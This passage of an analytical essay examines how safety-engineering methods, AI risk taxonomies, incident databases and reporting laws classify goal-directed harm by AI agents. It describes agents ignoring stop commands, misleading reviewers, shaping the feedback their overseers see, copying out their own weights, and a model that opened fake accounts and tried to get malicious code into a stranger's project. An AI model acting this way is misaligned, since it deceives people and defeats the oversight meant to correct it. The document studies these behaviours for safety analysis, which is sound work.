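Leveson's examples usually involve a false process model. The Mars lander's software registered a touchdown that hadn't happened, and the centrifuge controller had the wrong value for the speed. The agent in the second ferry scenario, however, has correct information. It opens the account because of its goal, so a more accurate sensor would make no difference.

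AISI's replays of the fake-accounts attack point the same way, because telling Mythos 5 not to attack did far more to stop it than facts about the maintainer did. In STAMP's terms, better feedback had little effect, but a different control action had a large one. (The replays don't prove that the model was using the correct information as it attacked.)

STPA does have a place for this kind of cause. The procedure that Carlucci and colleagues followed asks about four situations:

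- A controller has correct feedback but still acts unsafely.
- A controller acts unsafely because its feedback is wrong, late or missing.
- A controller chooses the right action, but the action doesn't reach the process properly.
- The right action arrives, but the process doesn't respond as expected.

Ten of their 35 scenario types belong to the first situation. Some of these involve a misunderstanding, as when an overseer lacks the expertise to recognise a problem. But in one, the controller knows the safe action and avoids it because it would be costly, and in another, the agent has learned to favour completing the task over obeying a stop command. In both cases the fault lies in the control algorithm, which includes whatever goal guides the choice. The objection therefore holds for many of Leveson's examples but not for the model itself.

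Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, instead attribute the wrong belief to the human. They studied a simple loop in which a human controls a process that contains an AI system. If the system has goals its designers didn't intend, and obeys only when obedience suits those goals, they classify the cause as a flaw in the human's process model, because the human wrongly assumes that the system shares the intended goal.

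This works well when the problem surprises the developer, but less well once the developer knows about it. An engineer who had read Anthropic's early warnings about its models might have had a fairly accurate picture of them and still given one too much access. The unsafe control action would then come from the engineer's decision, not from a false belief. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which people recognise that they should restrict a system but depend on it too much to do so.

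They also describe a case where disobeying is the safe choice because the AI system recognises that a command would breach a safety constraint. A controller that had refused to cut the engines 40 metres above Mars could have saved the lander. STPA can handle this case because whether an action counts as unsafe depends on its context, not on whether somebody ordered it.

### When the system shapes its own feedback

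Correct goals are of little use to a human overseer who can't see what is happening. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI system inside the controlled process may manipulate the information it sends back. A broken speedometer also misleads a driver, but an AI system may send false information in order to keep the overseer from intervening.

An agent can also affect its own oversight without deceiving anyone. Carlucci and colleagues describe a reviewer who receives new code with the agent's explanation of it, and who tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Over many months, the agent may also write more of the tests and documents that people use to decide what normal code looks like. Any bias in the agent's work can then become part of the standard for checking that work.

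These two problems came from a different method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is used to study how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent adapting its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate that assumption. STPA doesn't require the assumption, which is an advantage here.

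Their constraints would help with both honest and dishonest feedback. Human overseers should have access to data that no automated system has filtered, and the developer should keep its safety tests independent of the model they evaluate. In the ferry example, the company could keep its own record of every form that leaves its network, stored where the agent can't access it. The engineer could then check the agent's account of its day against that record.

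A goal can also connect scenarios that an STPA table lists separately. An agent may ignore a stop signal, give its reviewer a misleading report and work around a restriction because each helps it finish the same task. Carlucci and colleagues' scheme puts these actions in three different classes. An analyst who fixes them one at a time may assume that the fixes fail independently, when the same goal gives the agent a reason to defeat all of them, much as one power cut can disable several barriers.

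### What the security version adds

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended STPA to deliberate disruption and called the method STPA-Sec. They wanted security analysts to focus less on the threat that directly causes a loss and more on the structure that let the system become vulnerable to it. Defenders often know little about who will attack or why, but they can find out which functions they must protect.

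The steps stay almost the same until the search for scenarios, when the analyst also asks how an adversary could forge, change, block or read the information in the loop. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes may fail on landing because the brake controller receives a speed of zero. A sensor may give that reading briefly while the anti-skid system is operating, or an adversary may have forged it.

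For an AI agent, the analyst can ask the same question with the agent in the adversary's place. Could it change the log, influence the reviewer or delay the shutdown command? The analyst only has to consider what would happen if one of those actions helped the agent reach its goal, and can do so without believing that the agent is hostile.

Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, think this still gives analysts too little guidance. They object that STPA doesn't capture an attacker's intent, and that STPA-Sec doesn't separate intentional scenarios from others. Knowing the attacker's aim would show which weaknesses the attacker is most likely to use and help the analyst decide what to examine first.

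They therefore combine STPA with attack-defence trees. The attacker's aim goes at the top of the tree. Below it are the smaller aims that would achieve it, then ways to interfere with each part of a control loop, and finally the weaknesses that would allow this. Defences go beside the steps they block. Their case study is a cyberattack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, in which the attackers entered through the office network and eventually prevented a blast furnace from shutting down properly. A list of faulty valves and pumps would show how the furnace could overheat, but not why somebody would attack several parts of the plant in sequence.

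This objection is stronger for AI agents than for faulty valves, but in one respect it is easier to answer. The travel company knows the task it gave its agent, whereas a defender can only guess at an unknown attacker's aim. The company can put "get the fares when the permitted route fails" at the top of a tree, whose branches might include asking the engineer, finding a public source, opening a false account or using another program's access. Unlike a tree for a burglar, this one has branches that the company should keep open, so it should make asking the engineer easy while blocking the false account.

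The tree would miss an aim that the company doesn't know about. STPA's original starting point still helps in that case, because the constraint on outside websites applies whatever is at the top of the tree. Knowing a goal helps the analyst predict what an agent will try, and constraints based on losses give some protection when that prediction is wrong.

### Treating the goal as something people can control

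Analysts using STAMP have always had to deal with controllers that have their own goals, because many controllers are people. In her slides, Leveson calls operator error a symptom of a system that needs redesign, and draws attention to conflicting goals and pressure to keep production going. Her list of possible controls includes law, insurance, culture and people's self-interest as well as machinery. If a hospital pays doctors for speed, an analyst can treat the payment scheme as a cause of rushed operations without accusing the doctors of wanting to hurt patients.

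Barrett and colleagues draw a similar comparison between AI systems and organisations. A chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive does, and some of them may deceive. But AI systems may differ from people in how fast they act, how strongly they pursue a goal and how widely they can deceive. The controls also differ, because a hospital can change its payment scheme and doctors will probably respond, whereas a developer has to change an agent's training and may not know exactly what the agent learned.

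Training could nevertheless have its own control loop in the analysis, with the developer as controller, rewards as control actions, and test results as feedback. One constraint might be that training must not reward a result the system obtained by breaking a rule. If a model learned to open false accounts because they raised its score, the analyst could trace its goal to a decision about rewards. Barrett and colleagues identify development and deployment as stages with their own control loops, but their detailed analysis covers only a system already in operation. It also leaves alignment aside, so it can help people find where a wrong goal would cause harm, but not how to give the system the right one.

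Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for AI systems far more capable than people. Such a system might find a way around every constraint its overseers could devise, so no control structure would be effective. Barrett and colleagues think the analysis could still be useful in that case, because it might persuade the designers not to build the system.

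## How do AI risk taxonomies and incident rules record intent?

People who sort AI risks into categories, log incidents in a database or decide whether a law requires a report often have to decide at the start whether the harm was intended, while an engineer using STPA can leave that question until the last step. They don't all ask about the same party's intent, so they can file the same event under opposite headings.

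### Whose intent the taxonomies ask about

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a user wants the harm and the developer doesn't. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its actions will cause such harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The fourth area is structural risk, where no single actor is at fault. Together, misalignment and mistakes cover most of what Amodei and colleagues called accidents in 2016.

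The paper uses "knowingly" in a broad sense that doesn't require awareness. A system counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if it could in principle predict that reason, even if it can't put it into words. The reason must therefore be present in the system or its training. Under this definition, a loan program that rejects applicants from a minority group because of a learned bias is misaligned, although it has no plan to hurt anyone. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

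This makes misalignment broader than goal-directed harm. The paper describes the AI system in misalignment cases as "an adversary", which suits Mythos 5's fake accounts much better than the loan program. Google DeepMind used the wide definition to group risks that similar safeguards can reduce. For example, examining a model might reveal a learned bias as well as a hidden plan. The paper warns that the four areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, if a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, that would be both misalignment and misuse.

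In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell sort risks to society by human accountability, asking whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. One of their six types covers harm for which no single creator is mainly responsible. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The other five depend on the creators' intentions. A technology may have a bigger or worse effect than its creators expected, they may not care about the effect, or criminals or states may turn the technology into a weapon.

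In one of Critch and Russell's invented stories, an email program suggests replies and earns a reward whenever the user sends one. It learns that nervous users send more of its suggestions, so it keeps warning users that their friends may take offence, and people gradually come to distrust each other. The program selects the warnings because they raise its score, so the harm is goal-directed in the broad sense. Critch and Russell classify it as "worse than expected" because the company didn't design the behaviour and wouldn't have wanted it.

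In another story, a company's software learns to make its users create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company carries on because the strategy is profitable. Critch and Russell call this "willful indifference". The two programs behave in much the same way, but the category changes because the company knew about the problem and ignored it. Their scheme therefore records what Krueger wanted people to notice about developers, but not whether a program planned anything.

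Critch and Russell designed their types of AI risk as a decision tree so that every case would fit somewhere. They point out that covering every case doesn't guarantee that a taxonomy is useful, since one could also sort AI risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 doesn't use the system's intent to choose a category either. It lists loss of control under "malfunctions" and limits the term to systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An agent that breaks a rule during a test doesn't meet that definition if its operators can stop the test.

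### Separate columns for the actor and the intent

*The AI Risk Repository*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the taxonomy with the most obvious place for a deliberate act by an AI system. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks from existing taxonomies and coded each one by its cause. By March 2026 the collection held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

Slattery and colleagues started from an older scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, in which an AI system could become dangerous because of people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the environment, or the system itself. Only people could act "on purpose" in that scheme. Slattery and colleagues recorded the actor and the intent separately, which let them combine "AI" with "intentional".

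| Column | Value | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity** | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk. |
| **Entity** | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk. |
| **Intent** | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. |
| **Intent** | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. |

Both columns also have an "other" value for unclear or mixed cases.

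Under MIT's definition, an outcome is intentional if it was expected, whether or not it was wanted. The agent in the earlier example that was short of memory foresaw the lockout, so the lockout is intentional under this definition, as it would be under oblique intent, but unintended under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

It is also unclear whose goal counts. The natural reading is the goal of the entity that caused the risk, but Slattery and colleagues' examples of intentional risks include an AI system that somebody "intentionally programmed" to deceive, where the intention is the programmer's.

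Slattery and colleagues coded the causes of the 1,480 risks for which they had enough information. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They report intentional acts by AI systems only as rounded percentages: 5% after deployment, 3% at mixed or unspecified times, and less than 2% before deployment. These add up to between 8% and 10%, or roughly 120 to 150 risks. Intentional human acts account for about 23%, and unintentional acts by AI systems for about 20%.

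These figures describe what people have written about, so a danger that ten documents mention can appear ten times even if it has never occurred. The coders kept to each document's wording and didn't infer intent, so the 8% to 10% reflects how often authors describe AI systems as acting with a purpose.

*Astra* (2026) also classifies AI risks by timing, responsible entity and intent. Its examples of intentional harm are fake videos and state-sponsored disinformation, both human acts. Its example of unintentional harm is a healthcare chatbot that spreads misinformation because of poor data. Someone who learned the scheme from these examples might never think to describe an AI system's act as intentional, even though the scheme records both entity and intent.

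### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that had collected more than 1,200 events by October 2025, admits events regardless of intent. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Under the database's current editorial guide, a near harm needs a credible chain of events that almost led to a serious effect. Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a stranger's project should qualify.

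The AI Incident Database has an older field called "probable level of intent". An incident is "deliberate or expected" if the system acted roughly as at least one of the people or organisations responsible for it expected. It is an "accident" if the harm arose because the system acted in an unexpected way. Of 100 incidents with this field, the database lists 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as deliberate or expected.

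As with the viewpoint rule in insurance, the system's own purpose doesn't matter. But the field combines what the people involved wanted with what they expected. A coder who took Anthropic's earlier warnings about its models seriously could record the fake-accounts incident as "deliberate or expected". If Anthropic had published nothing, the same coder would probably have recorded an accident, so publishing warnings can make a developer look worse.

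The database also applies MIT's columns to its incidents. Mylius, who carried out the STPA of an AI company, generated these classifications automatically. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents:

| Entity | Incidents | Intent | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 699 | **Unintentional** | 560 |
| **Human** | 281 | **Intentional** | 416 |
| **Other** | 8 | **Other** | 12 |

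At least 127 incidents, or about 13% of the total, count as intentional acts by an AI system. The page doesn't show the exact number, but this minimum follows from its totals. It lists 416 intentional incidents, and only 289 incidents in total have an entity other than AI, so at least 127 of the intentional ones must have "AI" as their entity.

Other figures on the page show that most of the 127 or more "intentional" acts by AI were not cases of a system pursuing its own harmful plans. MIT has a separate category for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals or values. It belongs to a group with 261 incidents, and 253 of these are in a different category, for systems that lack ability or reliability. That leaves at most eight for conflicting goals. Some of the remaining "intentional" acts are probably frauds in which the automatic classifier recorded the AI tool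 as the cause, and others may be systems that did what their owners designed them to do.

The share of intentional incidents also depends on which incidents are counted. It is 42% on that page but 51% in an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applied the same categories to incidents from the same database. The tracker included 426 incidents involving malicious actors, compared with 283 on the database's page.

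### Six mechanisms, all sorted by human intent

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents from the same database by how the harm came about. Three mechanisms are intentional: somebody designed the system to do harm, misused it, or attacked it. The other three are unintentional: the AI system failed, the people overseeing it failed, or a system that worked properly did harm because it was unsuited to its surroundings, which Hoffmann calls "integration harm".

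In all three intentional mechanisms, the intent belongs to a developer, a user or an attacker. This suits Hoffmann's aim of identifying which person a safeguard should target. It also means harm that an AI system pursues on its own has to go under an unintentional heading, whatever the evidence about the system's purpose.

Some incidents already recorded are goal-directed in the broad sense. Starbucks introduced a program that scheduled shifts based on predicted customer numbers. Workers' schedules changed constantly at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. The program chose those schedules because they saved the company money, so it was working properly. Hoffmann classifies the case as integration harm because Starbucks had overlooked its workers' needs but probably hadn't meant to cause them hardship.

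Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm. Telling these apart would require knowing how companies made their decisions, which outsiders rarely do. Hoffmann treated harm in borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, so the figures probably understate how often developers foresaw the harm.

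Hoffmann tested the six mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was the most common, with 89. In another 48, somebody clearly intended harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether they had misused an ordinary system or built one for the purpose. The incidents come mostly from news reports, so the counts reflect what journalists cover rather than how often each kind of harm happens.

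### Do coders agree about intent?

There appear to be no published figures on how often people agree about intent when they code the same AI incident. Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk, with team discussion where needed, and say they have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way. They report agreement on 21 of 23 records in one trial, but the task was deciding which documents to include, not judging intent. Hoffmann gives no agreement rate.

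Two annotators independently classify each incident under CSET's second taxonomy, and others then review the results, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Comparing the two annotators' original answers to any question about intent would give the missing rate of agreement.

Such a figure would need careful interpretation, because coders can agree often by chance when most cases get the same label. Suppose two coders assigned labels at random but in the proportions of the database's older field, 72% accident, 24% unclear and 4% deliberate or expected. They would agree on:

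**0.72² + 0.24² + 0.04² ≈ 0.58**

That is 58% of cases without reading any of them. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

If real coders agreed on 70% of the cases, their kappa would be only about 0.29.

Even a high agreement score could hide disagreement about goal-directed harm, because such cases are still rare. If 20 incidents in 1,000 involved such harm, two coders could disagree about all 20 and still agree on 98% of the incidents. A useful test would have coders classify a batch of these cases, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the fake accounts.

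### What the law requires companies to report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many governments borrow, defined an AI incident in 2024 as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't an AI hazard. Neither definition mentions intent, and the words "use or malfunction" cover both working and malfunctioning systems.

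The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach but sets a higher threshold. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

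An incident can count as serious without anyone establishing what the AI system was pursuing. If a system shuts down a hospital's power, the hospital's loss determines whether the incident is serious, whether the system misread a sensor or cut the power deliberately to use the electricity elsewhere. But the definition of a serious incident doesn't cover a near miss, even if the system acted deliberately.

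The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, goes a little further. It sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model's weights leaving the developer's systems. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The deadline applies whether an outsider steals the weights or the model copies them out itself, so the developer has to report without first settling who was responsible.

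California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, comes closest to recording what a model was trying to do. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does it require actual harm? | Does the model's conduct or purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal** | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
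| **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised** | Yes | Sometimes |
| **Loss of control of a model** | Yes, death or bodily injury | Unclear, because the statute doesn't define loss of control |
| **A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring** | No, but the conduct must show a materially greater catastrophic risk | Yes |

The second kind depends on SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One way for a model to cause such harm is to act without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This wording leaves open whether an AI system can commit a crime, but it still involves intent, because murder and theft normally require a guilty state of mind. Anyone applying the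 clause would have to imagine a human doing what the model did and decide what that human would have been thinking.

The deception clause is the only one of the four that can require a report when nobody has been harmed. It exempts evaluations designed to bring out such deception, so the blackmail experiments would not have counted. The clause also protects only the developer's own controls, so it doesn't apply if a model lies to everyone except its developer.

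New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally had a broader test. The version that legislators passed in 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A developer would have compared the model's actions with the user's request, without needing to show deception. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, but the reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

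### One incident, many headings

AISI's July 2026 test, in which Mythos 5's fake accounts did no actual harm, shows how much these schemes differ. The table shows only whether the incident fits each definition, regardless of which country's law would apply.

| Scheme | What decides the category | Where the incident goes |
|---|---|---|
| ***An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*** | Whether the system knew, in a broad sense, that it was causing harm the developer didn't intend | Misalignment, though the misleading instructions could make it partly a mistake |
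| **Slattery and colleagues** | Which entity caused the risk, and whether the outcome was expected | AI and probably intentional, if Mythos 5 expected its code to harm the project |
| ***TASRA*** | What the creators intended and expected | "Worse than expected", although the incident is far smaller than the risks this scheme is for |
| **International AI Safety Report 2026** | Whether the system failed to operate as its developer or user intended | Malfunction, but not loss of control |
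| ***Astra*** | The responsible entity, and whether the harm was intentional | AI system. The intent is unclear, because the examples of intentional harm are all human acts. |
| **Hoffmann** | Whether a human intended the harm, and how it came about | Unintentional, as an AI failure, integration harm or both |
| **AI Incident Database, older intent field** | Whether those responsible expected the system to act as it did | Accident, unless Anthropic's earlier warnings made the conduct "expected" |
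| **OECD** | Whether harm occurred or plausibly could have | AI hazard |
| **EU AI Act** | Whether one of the listed harms occurred | Not a serious incident |
| **California's SB 53** | Harm, or deception of the developer | Not a critical safety incident, because Mythos 5 deceived the maintainers and not Anthropic |
| **New York's RAISE Act, as amended** | Much the same as in California | Probably not a critical safety incident |

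The entry for *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* depends partly on why Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas". If only the record of its work had misled it, the reason for the harm would be outside the system, as in the funeral joke. The replays are evidence against this, because the model kept attacking after AISI had corrected the record. The paper also counts a false belief as misalignment if training produced it, so a false belief that came from "motivated reasoning" would not make the case a mistake.

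Hoffmann's term "integration harm" describes AISI's part in the incident surprisingly well. A model that was working well did damage, or nearly did, because the testers had put it in an unsuitable setting with an open internet connection. The term doesn't cover the fake accounts, which are unlike any other integration harm in Hoffmann's report.

### What the disagreements change

Two databases could show opposite trends from the same events. Suppose a country records 100 AI incidents in one year: 50 malfunctions, 40 cases of human misuse and 10 cases of goal-directed harm. The next year, goal-directed harm rises from 10 cases to 30 and nothing else changes.

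| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| **Malfunctions** | 50 | 50 |
| **Human misuse** | 40 | 40 |
| **Goal-directed harm** | 10 | 30 |
| **"Unintentional" share, if only human intent counts** | 60% | 67% |
| **"Intentional" share, if an AI system's intent also counts** | 50% | 58% |

A minister who read the first database would conclude that AI products were becoming less reliable, while one who read the second might blame criminals. Neither would learn that AI agents had caused the whole increase.

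For reporting duties, whether a rule requires harm matters more than how it treats intent. The outcome tests in the EU AI Act are easy to apply, and a company can't use them to avoid reporting a death by arguing about what its model intended. But they exclude the cases that could give the most warning. The maintainers refused Mythos 5's code, so the incident would not have been reportable under any of the three statutes. AISI and Anthropic published their accounts anyway, but another developer might not.

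California's deception clause can cover a near miss, but it is harder to apply because deceiving a developer "to" get around its controls implies a purpose. A company would have to judge that purpose within 15 days of discovering the incident. A developer could honestly doubt whether the clause applied, or use that doubt as an excuse not to report. A rule based on conduct would be easier to apply. It could, for example, require a report whenever a model creates a false identity or gets past an access control without permission, which logs can usually show.

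Classification also affects which problems researchers work on. Google DeepMind's paper leaves mistakes out of its research plan because ordinary safety engineering already deals with them fairly well and they seem much less likely to cause severe harm. It does suggest remedies for them, such as making systems more capable, testing them in stages and checking their actions before they take effect. For misalignment, it recommends better oversight during training, followed by monitoring and access controls that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. Making a system more capable may help if it misunderstood the situation, but could make things worse if it understood well enough and was looking for a way past a restriction.

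Hoffmann's figures suggest different priorities. AI failures were the most common mechanism, and many of the systems involved were built for a single purpose, so Hoffmann warns against concentrating on the most powerful models. That conclusion is sound for past incidents, which include many wrongful arrests, biased scores and car crashes. But we can learn little from the sample about agents that can open accounts and write malicious code, since few people were using them when most of those incidents happened. If coders also file cases involving these agents under "AI failures", a funder looking at the totals will struggle to tell when such cases become common.

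The databases could avoid much of this by recording each party's intent separately. For AISI's test, an entry could state that neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted the harm, and that Anthropic had known of the tendency. It could also state that Mythos 5 chose the deception as a step towards its goal, and that nobody knows whether it considered the maintainers' interests. A coder who was unsure about the model's intent could leave that field blank and still record the rest.
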